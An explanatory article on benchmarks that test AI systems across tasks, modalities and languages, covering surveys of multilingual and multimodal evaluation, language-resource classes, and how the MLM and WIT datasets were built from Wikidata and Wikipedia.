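# Benchmarks that test AI systems across tasks, modalities and languages

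## What a multitask, multimodal and multilingual benchmark measures

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of questions or examples with known answers and a rule for scoring a system's responses. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish the results when they release it. A typical benchmark covers one kind of skill, on one kind of input, in English. A multitask, multimodal and multilingual benchmark tests a single system on several tasks, in several languages, with inputs such as text, images, speech and tables.

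### Items, answers and splits

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications on the faults of benchmarks, partly because the European Union's AI Act will use benchmark results to classify the most powerful models. They define a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a community of researchers has chosen as a shared way to compare models. By this definition, a dataset that only its makers use is not yet a benchmark, however good it is. They adapted the definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which includes training data as an optional part.

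An item is one entry in the test data, a question or example with its reference answer, which is the answer that counts as right. A task specifies the input and the expected output, such as an English sentence and its German translation. The metric depends on the kind of answer. Accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, is enough when the system picks from fixed options. When the system writes the answer itself, the metric has to give credit for partial overlap with the reference. The F1 score does this by combining the share of the system's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer.

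Many benchmarks also come with a training split, the items a system may learn from, and a test split, which it should not see beforehand. What the score means depends on how the two are related. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) split a single pool of items at random. A high score on a random split shows that a system can handle more items like those it was trained on, which may be less than it seems. In one common language task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models could answer many items from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote those sentences had left traces in the wording, such as a negation where the answer was "contradiction". A random split puts the same traces in both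 the training and test items, so a model can score well by learning them.

Contamination spoils a test when its items, or translations of them, were in a model's training data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) guarded against it in *GLUE*, a suite of nine English text tasks, by including four datasets whose test answers are private. A developer uploads the model's responses to a website, which returns the scores. Private answers help less with large models whose developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders cannot tell whether a question was in the data, and for a French question they would also have to rule out its English original. Hupkes and colleagues count this among the reasons it is hard to judge how far large language models generalise.

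A multitask system is one model that performs several different tasks, whereas the earlier practice was to train one model per task. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) rewrote every item in ten existing text datasets, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, as a question, a context and an answer. Translation items, for example, used the question "What is the translation from English to German?" The researchers then trained one network on all ten datasets, with no task-specific parts. Compared with networks of the same design trained on one task each, it scored far lower on translation (13.7 against 25.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation) and slightly lower on reading comprehension (74.3 against 75.5). It scored more than twice as high on extracting facts about relations that were absent from the training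 data (34.7 against 15.6).

McCann and colleagues add up the joint network's scores on the ten tasks, which total 571.7 out of 1,000 on validation data. They leave the total blank for the ten separate networks, which would need a way to choose which network gets each input before they could work as one system.

### One town, many cells

A modality is a form in which information reaches a system. Information about a town, for example, might come as a photograph of its church and river, an encyclopedia paragraph in French, its latitude and longitude, or a database entry recording that it is a commune and which country it is in. The coordinates and the database entry are structured data, meaning information stored in fixed fields or relations. Tables and knowledge-graph triples, which are facts in the form subject, relation, object, are also structured data. A recording of someone reading the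 French paragraph aloud would be another modality, speech. *MLM* (Armitage, Kacupaj and colleagues, 2020) contains photographs, text, coordinates and database entries for some 236,000 real settlements, but no speech.

A system could answer a question about this town ("Does a river run through it?"), pick out the photograph that belongs to the paragraph, or place the town on a map. These three tasks, four input modalities (photograph, written text, speech, structured data) and three languages give a grid of 36 cells, each with its own score. The table shows only the question-answering cells and which of those cells are filled by two familiar types of test. In the rows for written and spoken text, the paragraph is in the same language as the question.

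| How the town reaches the system | Question in English | Question in French | Question in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | English image-question test | | |
| Written paragraph | Multilingual text test | Multilingual text test | Multilingual text test |
| Spoken paragraph | | | |
| Coordinates and database entry | | | |

An English image-question test fills one cell here. Adding more English tasks on images would lengthen it into a strip along the task axis, and the strip would still be one language wide. The multilingual text test fills a whole row and no other. Both are homogeneous benchmarks, that is, benchmarks whose items all share one modality (or one pair of modalities, such as an image with a written question) or one language. Neither contains a French question about the photograph, which is a perfectly ordinary thing for a French user of a vision-language model to ask.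 (A vision-language model is one that takes images and text as input.)

The grid is less regular than it looks in the table. Coordinates and photographs without signs are the same in every language, so with these inputs only the question and answer change with the language. Some cells make no sense. For example, if the task is to locate a town and the input is its coordinates, the system already has the answer.

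### What "generalises" can mean

A system generalises when it handles something its training did not cover. In the example of the town, that could be Swahili, the photograph, or placing the town on a map, and success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and distinguished six types of generalisation, including generalisation across languages and across tasks. Their list does not include generalisation across forms of input, as expected in a survey of language research.

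Their notation for the data, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), helps distinguish the claims. Here x is the input and y is the answer, so p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given input. Translating the paragraph into Swahili or replacing it with the photograph changes p(x), but the right answer to the question about the river stays the same. Changing the task changes p(y | x), because the right answer for the same paragraph is now a square on the map instead of a yes or a no.

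To test a system in a new language, the tester needs training items with answers in one language, nearly always English, and test items in another. Doing a task in one language after learning it in another is called cross-lingual transfer. The test is zero-shot if the system has had no labelled examples in the target language and few-shot if it has had a handful. The same terms apply to new tasks. A Swahili score is hard to interpret without the system's English score on comparable items, and the difference between the two is the language gap. Parallel items have the same content in every language, so the gap cannot come from one language having easier questions, but translation may leave unnatural wording. In-language items, which are first written in the language being tested, avoid that problem and can cover things nobody would think to ask in English, but the English and Swahili scores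 then come from different tests. Even a sound comparison can give mixed results. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on Multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. After learning tasks from English labels, it did well in languages with other scripts but had systematic trouble between languages with different word order, such as English and Japanese.

To measure how a new input form affects a model's performance, a benchmark has to present the same content in both forms, with the same question and the same reference answer. The difference in score is the modality gap. If a photograph shows a river that the paragraph never mentions, the scores differ because of the river, and the difference doesn't measure how well the model reads compared with how well it sees. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*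 (2026) gives an example of the right design, in which the audio models AudioFlamingo and SALMONN received the same emergency query once as text and once as speech. The text version got a detailed answer that a person could act on, while the spoken version got a generic one. One such pair proves that the gap can occur, but estimating its size takes many pairs.

The claim that a system can do a new task is probably the easiest to overstate. A system that does ten tasks after training on all ten has not shown that it can do an eleventh. To test that, researchers must keep a whole task out of training and give the system only a description of it, with or without a few examples. Hupkes and colleagues describe a fairly clean version, in which researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on prompts from one set of tasks and test it on another set. The researchers can then at least check the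 fine-tuning data against the test, although the text from which the model first learned remains uncontrolled. The decathlon's gain on relation extraction is a halfway case, because the relations in the test were new to the network but the task of extracting relations was not.

A system might also do well when only the language or only the input form changes, yet fail when both change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 90 on English text, 80 on Swahili text and 82 on English images. The language gap is 10 points and the modality gap is 8. If the two losses added up, it would score 72 on Swahili images. If the real score is 60, the remaining 12 points are the interaction, the part of the loss that appears only when language and modality change together. Measuring it requires tests outside the text row and the English column of the grid.

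### How the grid filled up

Benchmarks have expanded across tasks, languages and modalities roughly one dimension at a time. In 2018, GLUE and the decathlon widened the range of tasks, but only in text and, apart from one translation task into German, only in English. Scores on GLUE rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Other researchers made similar suites for Korean, Russian, Indonesian and Romanian. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) then combined nine text tasks with 40 languages, using English as the only training language. In the same year, MLM varied modality and language together, with entries on settlements in English, French and German. *IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022) followed with four image-and-text tasks across 20 languages. Newer benchmarks cover combinations that these left out. *EXAM2* (2026), for example, has multiple-choice questions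 that combine speech, other sounds and music with images, in six languages including Malay.

### A scale for how much data a language has

The languages in such suites are rarely chosen at random, because it is hard to train or test a system in a language that lacks text and labelled datasets. The usual measure of these resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5. The classes are based on the number of labelled datasets for each language in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and on the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for the amount of unlabelled text. Each dataset counts as one, whatever its size, because hours of speech and pairs of translated sentences can't be measured in the same unit.

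| Class and name | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much plain text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
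| 4, Underdogs | Plain text close to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The two counts matter separately for cross-lingual transfer because a model can learn a language from plain text and a task from English labels. Transfer is therefore a realistic prospect for languages in class 3 and perhaps some in class 1, but class 0 languages have almost no data to start from. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed national languages. One has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 labelled resources, while the other has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 labelled resources.

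A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, which in practice means a language in one of the lower classes. Authors use the term loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found it or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of NLP papers, and those languages have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Giving a language's class number is more informative than calling it low-resource.

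The scale is dated. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia often misrepresents how much text exists in it, and proposes using Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, instead. In the 2020 count, Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3, and Swahili is in class 2. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scale predates large language models and replaces it with four tiers based on the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text, with boundaries at 5 million, 2 billion and 100 billion words.

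Massoud and Ahmadi provide the best check on whether the old Joshi classes still hold. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including grammars, dictionaries and presence in language models, and 1,882 of these languages also have a Joshi class. The median score rises from 7.7 in class 0 to 95.7 in class 5, and in 96.2% of pairs from different classes, the language in the higher class has the higher score. But the classes explain only 61% of the variation, and scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. The classes therefore rank languages from different classes reliably but describe any single language rather poorly. Of the six kinds of resource, benchmarks cover the fewest languages. Only 210 of the 8,168 appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks that Massoud and Ahmadi counted.

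## How far existing datasets are confined to one language and one or two modalities

Armitage and colleagues, who introduced MLM in 2020, argued that existing resources for multitask systems were too uniform. Some contained only text, those for computer vision consisted mainly of images, and those that mixed modalities usually paired two in a single language. They gave examples but no count, and their own comparison includes two multilingual exceptions, ImageCLEF and IKEA, which both pair images with text in English, French and German. Other researchers have since counted papers, benchmarks and datasets, but they used different samples and units, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their figures.

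### English as the starting point

Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, used the name "square one" for the typical experiment in language technology, in which a researcher trains a standard model on labelled English data and tries to raise its accuracy or F1. To find out how common such experiments are, they classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the field's main conferences. For each paper they recorded the languages and metrics in its evaluation, and whether it contributed to multilinguality, fairness, efficiency or interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output).

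Of these papers, 69.4% evaluated only on English and 38.8% used only accuracy or F1. More than half (56.6%) contributed to none of the four dimensions (multilinguality, fairness, interpretability and efficiency), about 37% contributed to exactly one, and 6.1% contributed to two or more. Most of the papers that contributed to two combined efficiency with another dimension, usually multilinguality. Fewer than 1% of all the papers combined any two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability.

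New datasets did not offset the conference's focus on English. Of the 35 papers in the resources and evaluation track, 77.1% worked only on English, which is above the conference average. Every paper in language grounding, which links words to the things they refer to, often in images, also worked only on English.

Ruder and colleagues did not count modality as a dimension because they considered a task either inherently multimodal or not. Their figures therefore can't be used to work out how many of the English-only papers were also text-only. The closest figure they give is the one for language grounding. Their sample also covers only one conference in one year, before large language models became dominant in the field.

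### Multilingual benchmarks for text

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers selected from some 370,000 preprints from 2021 to 2024. A small language model screened the abstracts, and the researchers reviewed the remaining papers by hand. They define "multilingual" as non-English, so a test in Chinese alone qualifies. They excluded benchmarks only in English, yet English is still the most frequent language in the collection, appearing alongside other languages in nearly 1,000 benchmarks, about half the total. Most of the papers (66.5%) contain only tasks in which the system chooses or labels instead of writing. News and social media make up 30% of the content, health 4.5% and law 3.8%.

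*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a much smaller sample more closely. It covers 51 public benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of each dataset from the papers, and people checked them. Because 22 of the benchmarks are suites that mix or reuse datasets, the team counted each pairing of a dataset with a language only once.

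The benchmarks include many languages with few resources but test them on few tasks. In the classification of Joshi and colleagues, which runs from class 0 (fewest resources) to class 5 (most), 65% of the 219 languages belong to class 0 or 1 and only 5% to class 5. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tasks into 15 categories. The class 5 languages (ten by their count, where Joshi and colleagues listed seven) have tests in a median of 14 categories and account for 360 dataset-language pairs, an average of 36 each. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three categories, often from a single benchmark.

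The few tests for poorly resourced languages also concentrate on a few tasks. For class 0 languages, translation makes up 29% of the dataset-language pairs and sentiment analysis or other classification makes up 25%, while coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of languages found in only one dataset, where results can't be checked against a second. According to the abstract, 36% of languages appear in only one benchmark. According to the main text, 37% appear in only one dataset, but the count given there is 48 of 219 languages, which is 22%. No table in the paper resolves this, so the true share could be from about a fifth to more than a third.

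The geographical spread is uneven too. Sub-Saharan Africa has 62 of the languages, largely because African-language researchers built benchmarks for them. Europe has 45 and South Asia 43, but the Americas have only 14 and Oceania has 2, although people there speak more than 1,400 languages.

Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of their benchmarks contain original, untranslated material, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 36% of dataset-language pairs are native to the language, 56% are translations from English and 8% are partial adaptations. The surveys differ mostly because Uppadhyay and colleagues count a dataset translated into 40 languages as 40 pairs. When they count whole datasets, 53% are original and only 35% are translations, which is close to the earlier survey. These figures imply that a translated dataset covers, very roughly, 2.3 times as many languages as an original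 one. The field's language coverage therefore comes largely from translation, which brings its own errors and risks of contamination.

Developers also make little use of existing multilingual datasets. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual dataset. The three most popular datasets each appeared in only four of the 23.

Both surveys are essentially about text. Wu and colleagues excluded multimodal datasets, and Uppadhyay and colleagues recorded each entry's script, language family and task but list no field for modality. Even the best-covered languages in these counts may therefore have no test that uses images or recordings.

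### Multilingual benchmarks with images

The best count for images is in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025), which compares 23 benchmarks that pair still images with text in several languages. Most cover between 4 and 30 languages, which account for less than a third of the world's population. Only five of the 23 include any language from class 0 or 1. A few other benchmarks vary the culture shown by using photographs from many countries, but all their text is in English.

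The number of languages is a crude measure of diversity, since Danish, Swedish and Norwegian count for as much as Danish, Tamil and Swahili. Manea and Libovický therefore added three other measures:

- **Mean pairwise syntactic distance.** A database of grammatical properties yields a distance for any two languages, which is larger the more their sentence structure differs. The measure is the average over all pairs in the benchmark. With n languages there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
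- **Grammatical feature coverage.** Another database, Grambank, records which of many possible grammatical features each language has. The measure is the share of all possible feature values that occur in at least one of the benchmark's languages.
- **Population share.** This is the number of native speakers of the benchmark's languages, divided by the world's population.

| Benchmark | Languages | Mean syntactic distance | Grammatical features covered | Population share | Images |
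|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARVL | 5 | 69.1 | 56.4% | 13.8% | About 4,900, different for each language |
| XM3600 | 36 | 62.9 | 91.8% | 49.2% | About 3,600, the same for all languages |
| MVL-SIB | 199 | 70.8 | 95.4% | 70.2% | 70, the same for all languages |

MARVL tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, in Turkish, Swahili, Chinese, Indonesian and Tamil. XM3600 tests image captioning. MARVL has the higher average distance between languages because its five languages are nearly all unlike each other and form only ten pairs. XM3600 has 630 pairs, and the closely related ones lower its average. Adding a language can increase feature coverage but never reduce it, so the benchmark with more languages usually has higher coverage. A researcher who wants to know whether a model copes with very different grammars might prefer MARVL, while one who wants to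 catch failures on some unusual feature would prefer XM3600.

The population share is the easiest of the three measures to misread, because a language contributes all its speakers even if the benchmark has only a few items in it. None of the measures accounts for images. MVL-SIB ranks first in the table on every measure of language, but it has only 70 images for its 199 languages. Manea and Libovický know of no measure of cultural diversity and offer linguistic diversity as a partial substitute.

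About two-thirds of the 23 benchmarks mainly test whether a model gives consistent answers across languages, typically by keeping the same images and translating the text. The rest at least partly test knowledge of particular cultures, and usually have different images and text for each language.

*GEM* (Su, Duan and colleagues, 2021) uses real queries from a commercial search engine instead of translations. One part covers images in 20 languages and the other covers video in 30, and both test whether a system can find the right picture or clip for a query and write a caption for one. The languages are those for which the search engine had the most images or videos. In the image part, each language has 1,000 test items, but English has 1,000,000 of the 1,153,000 items overall (87%), and Turkish, Galician, Croatian, Hungarian and Malay have no training items. The video part is far more even.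 English has 4,426 of its 99,202 items, and German has the most, with 5,316.

GEM also shows how a multimodal benchmark can become mainly a text test. In 2021, GEM reported results for a model called M3P, trained on the image part of the benchmark and scored by mean recall, which reflects how often the right image ranks near the top. With the image alone, M3P scored 43.85 in English and 15.80 in Korean. With the title of the image's source web page added, it scored 93.75 and 67.46. The query and the title are both text, so the model could do most of the matching without understanding the picture.

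### Suites that are broad in one direction

Benchmark suites that are broad in one respect are often narrow in others. XTREME has nine tasks and 40 languages, which Hu and colleagues chose from 12 families plus two isolates (languages with no known relatives), but it tests only text. If every task covered every language, there would be 360 task-language pairs, but XTREME has only 160 (44%). Labelling parts of speech, finding names, and matching sentences with their translations account for 106 of these. The other six tasks, which include question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, account for 54 of a possible 240. Only 19 of the 40 languages appeared in three or more of the datasets, and Hu and colleagues added the other 21 to widen the range of families. For analysis, they also machine-translated two English test sets into the remaining languages.

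*MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) brings together 15 datasets with 20 prediction tasks and ten modalities, including video, audio, tables, time series and readings from force sensors on robot arms. The tasks include detecting sarcasm in television clips, predicting whether patients in intensive care will die, and estimating share prices. No dataset has more than three of the modalities, however. Language is an input in only five of the 15 datasets, and it is English in all of them, according to *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025). *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a later version of MultiBench with 28 datasets.

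Chervyakov and colleagues list ten major multimodal suites. Nine are in English only, and the tenth, MMBench, adds Chinese. One of the nine, General-Bench, has over 700 tasks across text, images, video, audio and tables. Their own suite, MERA Multi, has 18 tasks on images, audio and video, all in Russian. It fills a gap for Russian but is still limited to one language.

Tests with sound show the same pattern. *EXAM2* lists 14 earlier entries for comparison, of which 12 are audio benchmarks without images and two are image benchmarks without audio. Thirteen are only in English, and the other, MMAR, has some recordings in other languages but no questions or answers in them. Lists like these need some caution, because researchers make them to show what their new benchmark adds and tend to leave out work that already has it. For example, neither list includes M3Exam or EXAMS-V, two exam benchmarks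 that Manea and Libovický count among their 23 multilingual image-text benchmarks.

Still, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal evaluation with no rival benchmark to promote, reached a similar conclusion. It acknowledges that its own coverage leans towards English, Western and vision-heavy suites because the literature does, and the gaps it names include audio, long videos and reading non-English text in images. *Syn-Omni* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also leans towards vision. It tested models that represent any input as a list of numbers, so that matching inputs get similar numbers. Of its 81 tasks, 36 use images, 23 use video, 12 use audio and only ten are audio-visual.

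| Suite | Tasks | Modalities | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME | 9 | Text | 40 |
| GEM | Retrieval and captioning | Text with images or video | 20 (images), 30 (video) |
| MultiBench | 20 | 10, at most 3 kinds per dataset | English |
| General-Bench | Over 700 | Text, images, video, audio, tables | English |
| MERA Multi | 18 | Text, images, audio, video | Russian |
| MLM | 2 | Text, images, coordinates, database entries | 3 |

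### Why the gaps persist

One cause is that researchers keep reusing the same English image collections. Flickr30k, from 2014, contains photographs with English captions. In 2015 another group used those captions to build SNLI, a text dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers made a version of SNLI with images in 2019, and in 2022 the IGLUE suite included a test derived from that version, XVNLI, with sentences in Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian. Multi30K contains translations of Flickr30k captions. xFlickrCo takes half its images from Flickr30k and half from COCO, which XTD also uses. Four of the 23 multilingual benchmarks therefore draw on two English sources. Manea and Libovický point out that such photographs are mostly Western and that many are more than ten years old, so the clothes and gadgets in them are out of date.

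Reuse is attractive because annotation costs money. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that translation lets one round of annotation serve many languages. Hu and colleagues trained only on English, partly because many tasks have labelled training data only in English and partly because a model then needs training only once per task. Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in their survey cost more than $11 million, assuming an average of ten cents per example.

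At ten cents each, 1,000 items for each of XTREME's 200 empty cells would cost $20,000, which is hardly prohibitive. Either ten cents is far too low for skilled work in less common languages, or money is not the main obstacle. The supply of people probably matters as much. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that researchers are the most common creators of datasets, and five countries (China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) produced at least 40% of the benchmarks surveyed by Wu and colleagues.

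Licences narrow the choice further. Hu and colleagues accepted only tasks whose licences allow the data to be used and redistributed for research, Su and colleagues kept only images under Creative Commons licences, and the four source datasets of *EXAM2* are also under Creative Commons. These rules make sense because a public benchmark has to share its data, but they limit a new benchmark to what others have already released. For *EXAM2*, that meant starting from English questions. Open material can also disappear, and *EXAM2* lost 129 of the 1,000 MMAR recordings because their links were dead or inaccessible.

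Ruder and colleagues also point to research incentives. They argue that novelty is judged against the square-one experiment, so the field rewards papers that differ from it in one clear respect. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the pattern itself. Seven of the eight papers that won the conference's Test-of-Time award in 2021 and 2022 had tested only on English, but those papers date from 1995 to 2011, when there was less data in other languages. One of the eight best-paper winners at the 2021 conference contributed to more than one dimension. That share is no lower than the overall rate of 6.1%, so it gives no sign that juries penalise such work.

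Researchers also have a scientific reason to change one thing at a time. Ruder and colleagues partly concede this when they call it sensible to keep an experiment's degrees of freedom low. A researcher who changes language and modality together needs four comparable test sets, instead of two, to separate the language gap from the modality gap.

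## Building items from a knowledge graph

Comparable test sets are easier to build if the researcher starts from a thing in the world instead of a text or a picture. A town, for example, has photographs, coordinates and encyclopedia articles in several languages, and the photographers and writers did not need to coordinate. A researcher who knows which town each item describes can pair any two items about the same town and test whether a system can match them too.

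A knowledge graph records how entities are related. Most of the datasets below use Wikidata, a multilingual database that volunteers and bots maintain. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (2025) defines Wikidata as a graph G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R is the set of relation types and T ⊆ E × R × E is the set of triples. In 2025 it had more than 100 million entities, 12,000 relation types and 10 billion triples. Each entity has a number that is the same in every language (Q42 is the writer Douglas Adams), and each Wikipedia article links to one such number, so a program can use a town's number to find the English, French and German articles about it. This definition excludes triples that end in a plain value instead of another entity, such as an entity's coordinates (P625) or an image of it (P18), although a multimodal benchmark depends on them.

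### From 2.5 million settlements to 236,000

Armitage and colleagues built MLM from a single type of entity, in six steps:

1. They chose the Wikidata type "human settlement".
2. They collected its subclasses. A subclass can have subclasses of its own, and following these links for up to three hops gave 910 of them.
3. They extracted the entities that belong to these classes, about 2.5 million.
4. They kept only entities with an image, coordinates and a Wikipedia article in English, French or German. About 240,000 remained, fewer than one in ten.
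5. They downloaded the images and the text summaries.
6. They divided the earth into cells that each contain between 20 and 500 entities, so cells are small where settlements are dense and large where they are sparse.

The filter on images, coordinates and articles probably affects the data more than any other step. It favours places that speakers of three European languages have written about, and 72% of the settlements are in Europe. It requires an article in only one of the three languages, so many settlements lack summaries in the others. The final dataset has 497,899 summaries for 236,496 settlements, an average of 2.1 each, which leaves about 30% of the possible summaries missing. These totals imply that between 11% and 55% of the settlements have a summary in all three languages. Only those settlements can be used to compare all three languages on the same places.

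Armitage and colleagues published three versions:

| Version | Settlements | Images | Summaries | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 236,496 | 412,422 | 497,899 | 1,685 |
| MLM-irle, for the benchmark tasks | 218,681 | 314,533 | 462,328 | 1,655 |
| MLM-irle-gr, balanced across the European Union | 22,501 | 31,621 | 47,508 | 452 |

The balanced version covers the 28 countries that made up the Union before the United Kingdom left, and weights them by population.

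The summaries in different languages are separate articles about the same place, whereas most of the multilingual image-text benchmarks that Manea and Libovický reviewed use translated texts. The French article may therefore mention a castle that the German one leaves out, so a lower score in German could be due to the language or to the missing castle.

### Two tasks and one loss

MLM has two benchmark tasks. In the retrieval task, the system gets a text and must find the matching image among 500 candidates, or gets an image and must find the matching text. In the location task, it must choose the map cell that contains the settlement.

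The multitask baseline learns both at once by minimising a combined loss, a number that grows with the system's errors on the two tasks. In its simplest form, such a loss is

L = w₁ · L_retrieval + w₂ · L_location,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of error counts. Retrieval systems of this sort turn each image and each text into a list of numbers, u and v, and measure how closely the two point in the same direction with the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1. A common loss is 1 − cos(u, v) for a matching pair and max(0, cos(u, v) − m) for a mismatched pair. It pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart until their similarity falls below a margin m. For a choice among fixed cells, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the system gives to the correct cell. A system that gives the correct cell a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one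 that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

The weights matter because the two losses have different scales. A retrieval loss of this form never exceeds 2 per pair, whereas a system that starts by guessing evenly among 1,000 cells has an initial location loss of 6.9. With equal weights, location errors would dominate early training. Poorly chosen weights can make joint training look useless for one task, or better for the other than it otherwise would.

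### What the scores support

Armitage and colleagues scored retrieval by median rank. The system orders the 500 candidates from most to least likely, and the median rank is the typical position of the correct one. Lower is better, and random guessing gives about 250.

| Task | Trained on one task | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 43.1 | 19.9 |
| Text to image | 32.5 | 11.9 |

Joint training cut the median rank by more than half in both retrieval directions but did not improve the location scores, a difference that a single average over the two tasks would hide. One plausible explanation for the retrieval gain is that learning where places are teaches the network something that photographs and texts have in common. For example, a photograph of half-timbered houses and a text that mentions Hesse both suggest the same region.

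The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because training stopped while every system's validation loss was still falling. A system with two training signals may simply learn faster, and the retrieval-only system might have closed part of the gap with more training.

Armitage and colleagues also give no score per language for MLM, so a reader can't tell whether the system matches French texts as well as English ones or gets most of its score from one language. The results don't show how well the system does outside Europe either. If a pool of 500 has the same mix as the whole dataset, about 360 of its settlements are European, so a system could do badly on African towns with little effect on the median.

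The European version would fix the imbalance between countries, but its location scores are not comparable with those of the larger version, because it very probably has fewer cells and choosing among fewer cells is easier. It has a tenth of the settlements and covers one part of the world. If every settlement belongs to a cell and cells in both versions hold between 20 and 500 settlements, the larger version has between 438 and 10,934 cells and the European one between 46 and 1,125. These ranges overlap, so the limits alone do not prove that the European version has fewer cells.

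Newer tests of location avoid this problem by measuring distance. *Where on Earth?* (2025) has 810 images, 500 for choosing the country from a list and 310 for naming the street. It counts a predicted position as correct if it lies within a given number of kilometres of the true one, a standard that doesn't depend on how many places the test includes. The best of 13 vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.32% in October 2025, and the best model with openly available weights averaged 34.71%. The models could search the web, so the scores partly measure how well they searched.

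### Pairing by picture instead of by entity

Shared images can also link texts in different languages. For *WIT*, Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) collected the images on Wikipedia's content pages and their accompanying texts. About 124 million pages in 279 languages gave some 150 million image-text combinations. Filtering left 37.6 million, with 11.5 million different images and 108 languages. Because editions of Wikipedia reuse each other's images, 3.1 million of the images have texts in more than one language. These yield over 50 million pairs of texts in different languages about the same image.

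Each image can have three kinds of text. The caption under the image on the page is the most relevant but the least common. The description on the image's own page in Wikimedia Commons, the image archive that Wikipedia uses, is the same wherever the image appears and may be in a different language from the article. The alternative text for screen readers was usually just the file name.

Much of an encyclopedia's imagery is useless for this purpose. Srinivasan and colleagues removed images under 100 pixels in height or width, images without a licence that permits research, and placeholders. They also removed maps, because the same generic map illustrates many places, and cut back heavily on flags and logos, which appear on many pages with little connection to the topic. MLM uses coordinates instead of maps to provide location.

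Raters then judged about 4,400 of the remaining examples in seven languages. Given the page as context, they found that the text fully described the image in 98.7% of the English cases and 96.6% of the others. The sample had 3,000 examples in English, 300 in each of five other large languages and 100 in Hindi, so the check provides little evidence about the smaller of the 108 languages.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a simple retrieval model that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. They trained one version on WIT and another on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million English image-text pairs from the web, and compared their recall at 1, the share of queries for which the right match ranks first.

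| Test set | Trained on WIT | Trained on Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| WIT, all languages | 0.346 | 0.048 |
| MS-COCO (English) | 0.074 | 0.145 |
| Flickr30K (English) | 0.054 | 0.111 |

The WIT model was seven times better on Wikipedia material and about half as good on photographs of everyday scenes. On Multi30K's Czech, German and French captions, it ranked the right match in its top five about 0.6% of the time. It apparently chose among 1,000 candidates, in which case guessing would score 0.5% and the model had learned almost nothing useful for those captions.

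Srinivasan and colleagues suspect the main cause is a difference in wording. A WIT text might name an artist, a building and a city, while a Flickr30K caption mentions only sculptures and trees. About 72% of the words in WIT's captions occur three times or fewer, compared with 43% in Conceptual Captions.

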